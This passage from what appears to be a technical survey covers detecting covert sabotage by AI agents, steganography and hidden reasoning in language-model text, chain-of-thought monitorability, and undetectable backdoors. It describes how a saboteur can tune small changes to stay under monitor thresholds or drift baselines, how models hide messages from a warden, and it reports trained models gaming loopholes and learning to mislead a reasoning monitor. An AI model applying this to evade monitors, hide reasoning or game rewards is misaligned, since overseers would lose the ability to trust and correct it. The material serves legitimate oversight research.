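These experiments don't refute the theorem, which concerns a fixed kind of hiding under stated assumptions. But an overseer who relied on one of these detectors and assumed square root growth because of the theorem would badly underestimate how much a saboteur could hide.

### What pooling requires

Accumulated evidence helps an overseer only if it keeps the records and tests them together. If a monitor judges each score separately and nobody counts its flags, the agent can add as much to every score as it could to a single one. At the same largest gap of 0.08 per test, the agent could add 0.2 to every score, or 200,000 in total over a million scores.

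The overseer also has to know which actions belong together. If one model produces 10,000 scores for each of 100 companies, and each company tests only its own records, the model can add 20 at every company, or 2,000 in all. A developer who pooled all million scores would limit the model to 200 in all, but privacy rules and customer contracts may prevent this pooling.

Pooling too widely can also hide tampering. If somebody has tampered with the copy at only one company, a test of the grand total mixes its scores with 990,000 from untampered copies, and the copy can add 200 where its own company's test would have allowed 20. An overseer therefore needs tests at both levels. Running 100 separate tests requires stricter thresholds to avoid false alarms, but the result about time slots suggests that this reduces the tests' sensitivity only a little.

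Deciding how to combine the evidence is harder. Averaging works well for detecting a small change spread evenly over all the records, but it can miss a large change in a few. Ker found that in many situations, someone hiding a message in a set of images does better not to spread it over every image. He describes the sender's choice of how to spread the message and the detector's choice of how to pool the evidence as a game in which neither side has a single best fixed strategy. In 2010 he listed how to pool evidence well as an open problem.

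### Monitoring without a fixed end

So far the overseer has collected n records and tested them once. In practice, AI systems run continuously, and an overseer wants to notice a change soon after it happens. Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection, and the standard method is CUSUM (cumulative sum).

CUSUM keeps a running total of evidence. After each score, the overseer adds log(q(x)/p(x)) to the total, resets the total to zero if it falls below zero, and raises an alarm if it reaches a threshold h. For an agent that adds m to each score, the log ratio is mx − m²/2, where x is the distance of the score above the honest average. Honest scores lower the total by m²/2 on average, and doctored scores raise it by the same amount. Without the reset, a long honest history would build up a large negative total, and a newly subverted agent could then doctor many scores before the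 total reached h.

Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, recount the classical results. When the overseer knows both distributions, no other rule with the same average time between false alarms has a shorter worst-case average delay. If false alarms come once every γ records on average, the delay for a fixed change is roughly log γ divided by the KL divergence. Because of the logarithm, an overseer can make false alarms a thousand times rarer without waiting much longer to catch a saboteur.

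That favourable result assumes that the saboteur doesn't adapt. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, let the attacker choose the size of the change with γ in mind. They measure damage as the size of the change times the delay before the alarm, which assumes that the alarm puts an end to the harm. Their formulas give these figures for the scoring example when false alarms occur once in a million scores on average:

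| Added to each score | Average number of scores before the alarm | Total added by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,500 | 150 |
| 0.01 | 60,500 | 605 |
| 0.0033 | 233,000 | 770 |
| 0.0001 | 937,000 | 94 |

An agent that cuts its change to each score from 0.1 to 0.0033 is much harder to detect on any one score, but it does five times more harm in total because it lasts much longer before the alarm. Smaller changes reduce the total harm only below about 0.0033. At 0.0001, the alarm comes barely sooner than a false alarm would have, but the agent does very little harm.

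So when detection cuts the harm short, making each action more covert can make the subversion more effective overall. The total damage is still limited, and its maximum grows only as √γ. Tolerating false alarms a hundred times as often would reduce that maximum from about 770 to 77. These figures are a best case for the overseer because they assume a CUSUM tuned to exactly the change the agent makes. An overseer who has to guess the size of the change will usually take longer to detect it.

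### Harms that add and harms that compound

In all these calculations, halving the change to each score halves the harm it does, but many harms shrink faster. If an agent moves a setting slightly away from its best value, the harm typically rises with the square of the error, so halving the error cuts the harm to a quarter. With an error of 0.2/√n each time, n actions do a total harm of n × 0.04/n = 0.04, so small harms of this kind don't add up to a large one however many actions the agent takes.

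Ramtin and colleagues (2026) cover the cases in between. They assume that the harm per step is proportional to the KL divergence raised to a power ρ between 0 and 1, and find that the maximum total harm grows as γ to the power 1 − ρ. When harm is proportional to the size of the change, ρ is ½ and the total grows as the square root of γ. As ρ approaches 1, the growth disappears. An overseer who wants to rely on accumulated evidence therefore needs to know how quickly the harm shrinks as the saboteur becomes more careful.

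Other harms compound, because each one multiplies the effect of those before it. For example, suppose a debt's growth rate varies by 1% at each step through ordinary chance, and an agent adds a fifth of that variation divided by √n, where n is the total number of steps. After 10,000 steps, the debt is about 22% larger than it would have been without the agent. After a million steps, it is more than seven times as large. The sum of the agent's changes is only ten times larger in the second case, and the evidence against the agent is the same in both.

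But honest debts in this example would also vary enormously, because chance variations compound too. Real institutions rarely let that happen. If accountants reconcile the balance every month and correct the errors they find, honest totals stay close to their target, and a steady drift away from it soon becomes noticeable. Checking the accumulated result can then reveal harm that no test of the individual steps would find.

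Compounding is worst when it shifts the overseer's idea of what is normal. Suppose the overseer compares each batch of 10,000 scores only with the previous batch, perhaps because the system changes so often that older records seem irrelevant. The agent adds 0.002 to every score in the first batch, 0.004 in the second, and so on. Each comparison involves a shift of only 0.002, which is too small to detect. After 100 batches, the agent is adding 0.2 to every score and has added about 101,000 in total. It could have hidden only 200 from an overseer who knew the original baseline. Comparing the last batch with the first would expose the change, because the difference is about fourteen times the standard error.

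## How much can a model hide in ordinary text?

In 1983 the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons posed the prisoners' problem. Two prisoners in separate cells want to plan an escape. The warden lets them exchange letters but reads every one, and will cut them off at the first sign of a code. Their letters therefore have to look innocent while carrying a second, hidden meaning. In AI oversight, the warden is the monitor, and the prisoners could be two agents working on one project or a single model writing notes that it will read later.

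*An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (Cachin, 2000) treats the warden's task as a hypothesis test between ordinary letters and letters with hidden messages. It measures security by the KL divergence between the two distributions. If the divergence is zero, the hiding is perfectly secure, meaning that no test can beat guessing, however many letters the warden collects. The square root law therefore doesn't apply in this case.

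The total divergence has to be zero. In *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, Wang and Moulin criticise Cachin's looser definition for long messages, which requires only that the divergence per symbol shrink towards zero. If it shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of symbols, a message of a million symbols has a divergence of only 0.001 nats per symbol but 1,000 nats in total, and the warden is almost certain to catch the sender.

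### When hiding is free

Suppose an agent writes progress reports, and at one point it would ordinarily call a problem "serious" half the time and "major" the other half. It shares a secret key with a second agent that reads the reports. The first agent encrypts one bit of a hidden message with the key, so that 0 and 1 are equally likely to anyone without the key, and uses the result to choose the word. Over many reports, each word still appears half the time, in no pattern that a reader without the key can find. The reports have exactly the same distribution as before, because the encrypted bit only replaces a random choice.

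Now suppose the agent would ordinarily write "serious" 90% of the time. It can't let a bit choose between the words, because "major" would jump from 10% of reports to 50%. It can still hide something by coding across many such choices at once, so that the rare word stays rare. The most it can hide is the Shannon entropy of the text, which measures how unpredictable the text is:

entropy = the sum of p(x) × log₂(1/p(x)) over all possible texts x.

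The receiver has to work out the message from the text, so the text must be at least as unpredictable as the message. Under perfect security, the text is exactly as unpredictable as ordinary text, so the message can't be more unpredictable than ordinary text.

| Chance of the likelier word | Bits hidden per choice | Choices needed to hide 100 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 100 |
| 90% | 0.469 | 213 |
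| 99% | 0.081 | about 1,240 |
| 100% | 0 | impossible |

If hidden bits stand in for harm, the harm-detection frontier for the 90% case starts at 0.469 bits per choice, which the agent can hide with zero detectability. Beyond that, detectability rises quickly. If the agent writes "major" 20% of the time, it can hide 0.72 bits per choice, but each choice adds 0.044 nats of evidence. After 100 choices, its record would typically be more than 80 times as likely to come from an agent that was hiding something as from one that wasn't.

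When all the alternatives are equally likely, a sender cannot hide more by giving up perfect security. A sender whose cover is a series of fair coin flips can already hide one bit per flip, the most that any two-way choice can carry. Wang and Moulin prove more generally that perfect security does not reduce capacity if the symbols are equally likely and the limits on how far the sender may alter the original apply equally to all of them.

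In theory, a sender can reach the entropy limit. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) shows that for sources in which each symbol depends on a fixed number of earlier ones, the number of hidden bits per symbol approaches the entropy as messages get longer. The sender needs to know how far back the dependence reaches, but not the probabilities.

### Language models as a hiding place

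Nobody knows the true distribution of photographs, but a program running a language model can read the exact probability the model assigns to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) describes a 2023 method by de Witt and colleagues that preserves the model's distribution perfectly. However, the receiver sometimes decodes bits wrongly, and the calculation is slow for a full vocabulary.

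How much a model can hide depends on what the reader can see. Different sequences of tokens can spell out the same words, so *A High-Capacity and Secure Disambiguation Algorithm for Neural Linguistic Steganography* (2025) derives a limit from the entropy of the visible text instead of the underlying tokens. If ordinary reports had half a bit of entropy per word, a 1,000-word report could hide 500 bits, almost the length of two 256-bit encryption keys. According to *A high-capacity linguistic steganography based on entropy-driven rank-token mapping* (2025), modern models have less entropy in their token predictions, which lowers the capacity. When capacity is low, the two parties must exchange more messages, and frequent contact can raise suspicion.

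These results concern a program that controls how words are drawn from the model's probabilities. Hiding a message is harder for a model acting without such a program, because it has to estimate what it would ordinarily have written and then steer its own output. An overseer who records the model's probabilities could also see a trace that the text alone doesn't show. If a hidden bit has already determined that the next word is "major", the model may give that word a probability near 100%, where an honest model would give it 50%.

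An overseer who detects nothing can still reduce the capacity by altering the text before it reaches the receiver. In Wang and Moulin's coin-flip example, a warden who reverses each flip with probability D reduces the capacity to 1 − h(D) bits per flip, where h(D) is the entropy of a choice with probabilities D and 1 − D. Reversing 11% of the flips halves the capacity, and reversing half of them reduces it to zero. The equivalent for text is to have another model paraphrase it, although some codes survive this.

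A sender may be able to hide more from a real monitor than Cachin's model allows, because it only has to pass the test that the monitor actually applies. In *Capacity of Steganographic Channels*, Harmsen and Pearlman (2008) calculate how much information a sender who knows the test can get past it. In one of their examples, the monitor flags any binary string with more ones than zeros. If ordinary messages are 1,001 fair coin flips, this monitor flags half of all innocent messages. Yet the sender can avoid the flagged strings and still choose from 2¹⁰⁰⁰ others, so it can hide 1,000 bits per message instead of 1,001. This monitor checks each message separately, but an overseer who counted flags across messages would notice that the sender never triggers one. An innocent sender has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of sending ten messages without a flag.

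### Measuring what a hidden message makes possible

The number of hidden bits is a poor measure of harm. Two prisoners who have already agreed on a plan need only one bit to signal "tonight", and even a thousand bits do no harm if the receiver can't use them. Cachin's definition also assumes that the warden knows what innocent letters look like. This is circular for a model's chain of thought, because to collect innocent examples, someone must already know which texts hide nothing.

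*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines hidden content by its effect on decisions. It compares a receiver, who may know the code, with a trusted observer of similar ability who doesn't know it. Both attempt a task with and without the text.

gain = the best score achievable with the text − the best score achievable without it

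steganographic gap = the receiver's gain − the observer's gain

A positive gap means the text contains something useful that only the receiver can extract. In Simmons's prison, the warden would show the letter to the second prisoner and to an equally clever guard, and see whose planning improved more. Cachin's definition is a special case in which the task is to tell whether a text has anything hidden in it.

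In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained small models to track a coin through a series of flips while writing in private code words. Reading its own text raised one model's accuracy by 52 percentage points. A model that had learned half of the code words gained 37 points from the same text, so 29% of the useful content was hidden from it. For a model that had learned none of the code words, 92% was hidden. Giving an observer more time to think reduced the gap, because the observer sometimes worked out the code.

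This approach can reveal a perfectly secure message, which no test of the text alone can do, because the overseer also examines what the receiver does next. But the overseer must be able to intercept the text, replay it to both parties and score their decisions safely. The effects must also appear during the test. A receiver that stores an instruction for next month shows no gain today, and one that suspects it is being tested could pretend to have learned nothing.

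The result also depends on the task. When the researchers scrambled the words in a text but left its numbers alone, observers could still use it to answer arithmetic questions, so the gap was close to zero. The gap was large when observers had to find remarks showing that a model knew it was being evaluated, because those remarks were in words. An overseer who tested only the arithmetic would have concluded that nothing was hidden in the text.

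A gap of zero does not mean that the text is honest, either. The researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications and then decide them from its own summaries. They used training data that favoured applicants of one nationality, but penalised the model for mentioning nationality. The model learned to convey the same information through a positive or negative tone, and its decisions matched the biased labels about 90% of the time, compared with 70% for the honest rule. Any capable reader could pick up the tone, so the observer predicted the decisions as well as the model did. But a monitor that searched for explicit mentions of nationality would have missed the bias.

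### Hidden messages and hidden computations

Hiding reasoning in ordinary text is much harder than hiding a message. A sender can prepare a message in advance and then only has to hide it in the text. To hide its reasoning, a model has to write each intermediate result in disguise and read it back to calculate the next one, while the visible text still makes sense as a discussion of something else.

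A model needs to write out intermediate steps only for some problems. A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can take before writing anything down. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) illustrates this with a shell game, in which a ball starts under one of five cups and a series of moves rearranges them. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds, a model of fixed size can follow the ball internally for only a limited number of moves, and in a longer game it has to write down where the ball is. A running total is easier because the model can add the numbers in parallel, so a correct total doesn't show that the model used its written text.

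Schulz and colleagues found that models learned to pass hidden messages far more easily than they learned to do hidden reasoning, except when the visible task made it especially easy to hide information.

If a model couldn't plan an elaborate attack without writing out the plan, and couldn't disguise the writing, then a chain of thought with no plan in it would be good evidence that there was no plan. Skill at hiding messages wouldn't directly undermine this safety argument, but it would still allow harm that needs coordination and little thought, for example by letting the model tell another agent when to act.

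### Reasoning that leaves out the important part

A model can also mislead a monitor without hiding any computation. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) analyse when a chain of thought helps a monitor predict some property of the output, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. They compare the best possible monitor that reads the prompt and the chain of thought with the best one that reads only the prompt. Reading the chain of thought improves accuracy by between zero and √(2I). Here I is the mutual information between the chain of thought and the property, given the prompt, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If I is 0.02 nats, for example, the chain of thought can add at most 20 percentage points to accuracy.

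A model's reasoning may be closely connected to its output and still be useless to the monitor. A coding agent's notes might determine every variable name in its program but give no hint whether the program cheats. Even when the relevant information is present, a real monitor can fail because it can't interpret the reasoning or because it judges the output badly. Anwar and colleagues expect bad judgement to be the main problem with current models, because these models have limited ability to reason in hidden codes. If a model did use a private code, the best interpreter would be a copy of that model, but the copy might share its aims and decline to report them.

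To see what training does, they gave small models of about seven billion parameters three kinds of task with a loophole:

- In coding problems, a program that passed two visible tests earned full reward, even if it failed a third, hidden one.
- In hard mathematics problems, any negative number counted as correct.
- In a translation task, the models turned theorems into a formal language, and any statement with valid syntax earned the reward, even if it was trivial.

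Some models received a reward only for the task, while others also received one when a monitor reading their reasoning judged that they weren't cheating.

In the mathematics and translation tasks, the reasoning became misleading even when models were not rewarded for satisfying the monitor. Models wrote what looked like a genuine attempt, including correct intermediate steps, and then gave an answer that used the loophole. Adding the reward made the reasoning more misleading in all three settings. On the coding problems, the model cheated less for the first 400 or so training steps, then learned to deceive the monitor and went back to cheating. Cheating still generally spread more slowly with the monitor than without one.

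The misleading text was in ordinary language. In the coding task, models trained on the task alone scored 4 out of 4 for legibility but only 0.81 for coverage, which measures how fully the reasoning accounts for the answer. Cheating in these tests took almost no reasoning. A model can spend its whole chain of thought on a reasonable solution, then ignore it and answer "−1". Monitoring that relies on the model needing written reasoning to cause harm offers little protection when the harm is this simple.

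Developers may be able to train models to reason in ways that are easier to monitor. Anwar and colleagues rewarded models for reasoning that made their particular answers easier to predict, and the monitor stayed accurate even while the models had an incentive to mislead it. Cheating disappeared from the coding task, never took hold in mathematics and became less common in translation. The researchers also report that models generally didn't develop private codes, though the theory doesn't rule them out.

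Keeping reasoning readable may reduce task accuracy. In a separate test on science questions with a larger model, accuracy was 81.6% after training with the new reward and 91.4% after training on the task alone. But accuracy was 90% or higher when the prompt included an explanation of how the reward worked, so the drop may come from that particular set-up.

### Models that compute more internally

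If models write out their reasoning because they can't do enough of it internally, changing how much they can do internally should affect what a monitor sees. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) tested this on models that pass each token through the same layers several times. Running more loops gives a model more computation per token without adding parameters.

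The researchers gave models questions along with a hint, such as a user's guess at the answer, and checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged using it. Their score adjusts for questions that a model would have answered correctly anyway. If the hint raises the success rate from 40% to 80%, at least half of the successes depend on the hint, so a monitor should flag at least half of them. If it flags 30% of the successes, the score is 0.3/0.5, or 60%.

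When a 1.4-billion-parameter model was prompted to conceal what had driven its answers, doubling the loops from four to eight lowered its score from 78% to 42% on logic questions, from 41% to 24% on science and from 54% to 44% on engineering. On the other five tasks, the trends were weaker or different. The falls don't seem to reflect a general loss of ability, since changes in the score were almost uncorrelated with changes in how often the models answered correctly.

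Wang and colleagues also compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth and found no sign that the looped models were systematically harder to monitor. This comparison is less controlled because the models also differed in training. The two results suggest that extra internal computation can help a model conceal what it used, at least when instructed to, but that looping by itself doesn't make reasoning unreadable.

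The largest current models may matter more than these small ones. Wang and colleagues cite a statement by OpenAI researchers that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is substantially less monitorable than those of its predecessors. They also cite separate work showing that the model can solve complex problems without writing any reasoning. Some people have speculated that the model uses loops, which could explain these findings. Greater general capability could also explain them, and earlier work found that more capable models tend to be less monitorable.

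### A law or a present limit?

Two limits on hidden reasoning look permanent. Perfectly hidden notes can't contain more information than the entropy of the ordinary text, and, if the complexity conjecture holds, a model of fixed size can't follow an arbitrarily long chain of dependent steps without notes. Neither limit determines how much hiding its reasoning hampers a model on a particular task. Models have had much more difficulty learning to hide their reasoning than the entropy limit requires, and the exception that Schulz and colleagues found shows that at least some of this difficulty depends on the task.

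In the shell game, recording which of five cups holds the ball takes log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits. In text with half a bit of entropy per word, a model would need roughly 4.6 words to hide each note, compared with one word to write it openly. That overhead per note is permanent, but the number of notes can shrink if the model can work out more moves internally. A game of 100 moves requires about 460 words of cover text if the model has to make a note after every move, but only about 46 if it can work out ten moves between notes.

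Better models can therefore hide a computation in fewer words because they need fewer notes. More predictable text increases the number of words needed. At a tenth of a bit per word, each hidden note would take 23 words, and the model that could manage ten moves at a time would again need more than 200 words. An overseer can make long hidden computations harder by keeping the visible text short and predictable, but this doesn't help against a model that can do the whole calculation internally, since it needs no hidden notes.

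## Can a backdoor be both undetectable and fully effective?

A backdoored model's harmful behaviour stays hidden in its weights until a trigger appears in its input. The model doesn't have to hide messages or reasoning in its text, and an overseer who tests it before use may see nothing wrong. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some such backdoors are impossible to find in practice if standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

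Their example is a bank that hires an outside company to train a classifier, a model that sorts loan applications into approvals and refusals. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on a sample of applications. But a dishonest company could make the classifier approve any application after a tiny change, such as to the final digits of the amount requested, and sell this service to borrowers.

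### What "undetectable" means

In the formal definition, the dishonest company has two programs. One trains the classifier and also produces a secret key. The other uses the key to make a small change to any input, which reverses the classifier's answer. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test A satisfies

|Pr(A flags a backdoored model) − Pr(A flags an honest model)| ≤ negl(n).

Here n is the security parameter, which sets the level of security much as the length of a password does. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, and negl(n) is a quantity that shrinks faster than one over any power of n. The left-hand side is the gap between the detection rate and the false alarm rate. This definition, which cryptographers call computational indistinguishability, resembles total variation distance (TV) but covers only efficient tests, the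 ones somebody could run in practice.

Undetectability has a weaker and a stronger definition. In the weaker one, black-box undetectability, the tester can only submit inputs and see the model's answers. In the stronger one, white-box undetectability, the tester can also read the entire model, including every weight.

### Why finding the backdoor would mean forging a signature

The black-box result uses digital signatures. A signer signs a message with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody without the private key can feasibly forge one. Secure signature schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of cryptography depends on such functions.

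The backdoored classifier treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the answer specified in the message. Otherwise it gives the same answer as the honest classifier. The two classifiers therefore differ only on inputs with a valid signature, and a tester who found such an input would have forged a signature. If a random string has a 2⁻¹²⁸ chance of being valid, someone who tried a billion random inputs a second for ten billion years would have about a one-in-a-trillion chance of finding a valid signature.

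This method works on any classifier. It also prevents copying, because someone who has seen many triggered inputs still can't sign a new one. Its weakness is that anyone who reads the model can see the signature check, although they can't trigger the backdoor.

### Hiding a backdoor from someone who reads the weights

For the white-box result, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues used a simpler kind of network, which computes many features of the form

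cos(2π(g·x + b)).

Here x is the input, g is a list of random numbers from a normal distribution, b is a random shift, and g·x is the sum of the products of the matching entries in g and x. Training sets only each feature's weight. The classifier's answer is the sign of the weighted sum of the features.

The dishonest trainer draws each g from a slightly different distribution. The draws look normal to anyone without the secret key k, but g·k is always very close to a half-integer, such as 1/2 or 3/2. Adding k to an input therefore shifts the angle in each cosine by almost exactly an odd multiple of π. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, this changes the sign of every feature and therefore of the answer.

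The proof that nobody can find this backdoor is a reduction, which shows that a successful detector would also solve a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard. Suppose a program could tell backdoored networks from clean ones. Anyone with lists of numbers of unknown origin could then train a network with them and run the program on it to learn whether the lists came from the normal distribution or the disguised one. Earlier work shows that an efficient way to do this would let quantum computers efficiently find short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers depends on this search being infeasible.

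The trainer tampers only with the random numbers. A client who verified the training data and every training step would still miss the backdoor unless they also checked where the random numbers came from.

But this backdoor is easy to copy, because anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get k. Although it is undetectable, it may also add little to the attacker's power. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that people without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that work even better than the planted ones.

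### Obfuscated networks and language models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended the white-box result to any training method, if the developer obfuscates the finished model. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is hard to understand. The paper relies on a strong form called indistinguishability obfuscation. This means that if two programs of the same size give the same output for every input, no efficient test can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

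The backdoored model contains a fixed number and a check that part of the input can pass only by generating that number. The generator is pseudorandom, which means that it stretches a short seed into a string twice as long that looks random. The proof compares three models:

- In the backdoored model, the fixed number came from a secret seed, and anyone who knows the seed can pass the check.
- In an intermediate model, the fixed number is truly random. There are far fewer seeds than possible numbers, so almost certainly no seed produces this one and no input can pass the check.
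- The honest model has no check.

Distinguishing the backdoored model from the intermediate one would require breaking the pseudorandom generator. The intermediate model behaves exactly like the honest one, so obfuscation makes those two indistinguishable as well. Therefore, no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from the honest one.

For a language model, the trigger has to be a code hidden in an ordinary-looking prompt. Kalavasis and colleagues assume that a suitable method of steganography exists and don't build one. They also assume that honest developers obfuscate their models, since otherwise obfuscation would look suspicious. They call their constructions purely theoretical, and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that indistinguishability obfuscation is still impractical.

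### Hiding from unlimited computing power

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa describe a backdoor that, unlike those above, doesn't rely on limits to the tester's computing power. It applies to networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers into m, and whose later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. The backdoor's key lets the trainer alter any input substantially while keeping the network's output almost the same, which could make a harmful input pass for a harmless one. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the total variation distance between honest and backdoored networks is at most about √(m/n). Compressing the input 10,000-fold would keep this distance to roughly 0.01, so even a tester with unlimited time could barely tell the two apart.

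This is consistent with the bound on harm from detection theory, which applies only if harm depends solely on what the overseer sees. Honest networks of this type contain similar pairs of inputs, which an exhaustive search would eventually find. The dishonest trainer delivers almost the same network as an honest one would, but knows where a set of these pairs is. The harm depends on that knowledge, which isn't in the weights the overseer examines, so the bound doesn't apply.

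### Where the attacker pays

Under their assumptions, these theorems rule out a universal tradeoff between covertness and effectiveness. The signature backdoor gives its owner full control over the classifier's answers, yet black-box tests before use have practically no chance of detecting it. The obfuscated version gives the same control and is just as hard to detect, even for testers who can read the weights. In both cases, the attacker would gain nothing by accepting a higher risk of detection.

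The attacker needs control over training or the finished model. Someone who can only add examples to the training data has much less power. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues expect that backdoors planted this way would usually not meet their definition of undetectable, because existing statistical methods can find traces of them.

The attacker also has to get the trigger to the model. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, imagine a tax office that uses a backdoored model to screen returns. A tax evader gets a fraudulent return accepted by writing "133 E 64th St." instead of "133 East 64th Street". The office could block this trigger by putting every address into a standard format before giving it to the model.

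Using the backdoor also has effects that people can notice. Suppose a bank makes 100,000 loans and expects 3% of borrowers to default. The number of defaults has a standard deviation of about 54, so ten fraudulent loans would be indistinguishable from ordinary variation, but 500 would stand out. Evidence therefore accumulates with repeated use, as it does with any other series of small harms. This gives little protection against an attacker who needs to use the backdoor only once.

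### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An overseer may be able to make a backdoor useless without knowing whether it exists. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

Their method builds on a technique from the 1980s for correcting faulty programs. If a program adds numbers but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs, a user can still find x + y by choosing a random number u and using the program to calculate (x + u) + (y − u). This takes three calls to the program, so the result is wrong at most 45% of the time. Repeating the calculation with different values of u and taking the most common answer almost always gives the right one, even if the program fails on x + y itself.

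The same idea works on a backdoored model if the correct answers are close to a linear function of the input. The overseer picks two random inputs that lie on a straight line with the suspicious one, chosen so that each looks ordinary on its own. The model is accurate on most ordinary inputs, so its answers to these two are probably correct. The overseer extrapolates from these answers to estimate the right answer for the suspicious input, then repeats the process with new pairs and takes the median estimate. The number of queries doesn't depend on the number of input features.

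However, extending the line magnifies errors. For an input with n features, the basic version guarantees an answer within δ of the right one only if the model is usually accurate to within δ/(20n). With 100 features and δ = 1, the model usually has to be accurate to within 0.0005.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also have methods for polynomials and for functions dominated by a few simple patterns, such as small decision trees. Both require the overseer to know what form the correct answers take and how inputs are distributed. The proofs don't cover tasks such as writing software, where correct answers don't follow a formula like these.

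Another defence, from the 2022 paper, averages the model's answers over many slightly altered copies of the input. This works if the correct answers vary smoothly with the input and the alterations are larger than the attacker's change. But an attacker who knows the size of the alterations can make a bigger change, and averaging over larger alterations makes the model less accurate.

### Recognising the trigger when it arrives

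Instead of inspecting a model in advance, an overseer can examine each input as it arrives and ask whether it is a trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this problem as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an honest function f.
2. Chance selects a trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function that gives a different answer on the trigger but disagrees with f on at most a share ε of all inputs.
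4. The defender receives either f with a random input or the backdoored function with its trigger, and has to say which.

If the defender has unlimited computing power, the defender's success depends on the VC dimension of the set of functions the attacker can choose from. The VC dimension measures how flexible the set is. It is the largest number of inputs to which the functions can assign every possible combination of yes and no answers. The defender can win almost every time if and only if ε is small compared with one divided by the VC dimension.

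The defender wins by training new models on small samples of the suspect model's own answers. A small enough sample probably contains no input on which the backdoored function differs from f, so the new models learn the honest behaviour. The defender flags an input if most of the new models disagree with the suspect model about it. The proof gives an error rate of at most about 15dε, where d is the VC dimension and ε is the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects. If d is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, the defender is wrong at most about 1.5% of the time. If it affects one input in ten thousand, the bound is above 100% and so guarantees nothing.

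This defence works better against rarer backdoors, which are harder to find by testing the model on random inputs. But a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters, so for a network with a billion parameters, the formula guarantees nothing unless the backdoor affects fewer than one input in 15 billion.

The strategy can also take exponentially long to run. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists whenever the functions can be learned efficiently from examples. For some functions, defence is even easier than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input, and the defender only has to count the tests before the tree reaches an answer. Suppose the honest tree has 1,000 end points, inputs are uniformly random, and the backdoor affects at most one input in a trillion. To single out so few inputs, the honest and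 backdoored trees must apply at least 40 tests between them to the trigger. The honest tree applies 20 or more tests to fewer than 0.1% of random inputs, so an input that requires 20 or more is very probably a trigger.

But if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defence exists for functions as flexible as general computer programs of moderate size. An attacker can change a program's answer on a single input and obfuscate the result so that an efficient defender can detect the change only slightly better than by guessing, even when given the trigger.

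The positive results also require the trigger to be chosen at random. If the attacker could choose it, they could take two functions that differ on only one input, and the defender would have no way to tell which was the original. This matters for AI systems that behave well in training and badly later, because their trigger would depend on their own reasoning about whether they were still in training. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the Alignment Research Center's summary of its own work, warns that retraining such a system might reproduce the problem. It adds that developers have an advantage over the defender in the game because they can observe the whole training process. In the game, a defender who saw the attacker's secret key could easily recognise the trigger.

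### Detecting backdoors in ordinary models

The white-box proofs concern specially constructed models. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) applied similar ideas to modern image classifiers, and none of the five defences they tried removed the backdoor without making the model unusable. They conjecture, but do not prove, that the backdoor is undetectable. In the 2022 construction, the honest weights come from a known random distribution, which provides a precise baseline. Nobody knows the corresponding distribution for an ordinarily trained network, which makes it harder both to prove that a backdoor is undetectable and to detect one.

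Backdoors that researchers train into language models in the usual way tend to leave clues. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger could also produce the harmful behaviour. With a cryptographic key, by contrast, a close match does not work. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model that repeats a hostile sentence when a prompt begins with a particular marker containing the word "deployment". The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first. These phrases did not trigger the backdoor, but they would give an investigator a good idea of where to look.

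Some methods recover the trigger itself. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a Microsoft scanner identified 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, without being given the trigger or the output. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but that sample is too small to rule out a false alarm rate as high as about 20%. When the backdoor made models write insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next, the scanner found a working trigger for most, but not all, of the six models. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have.

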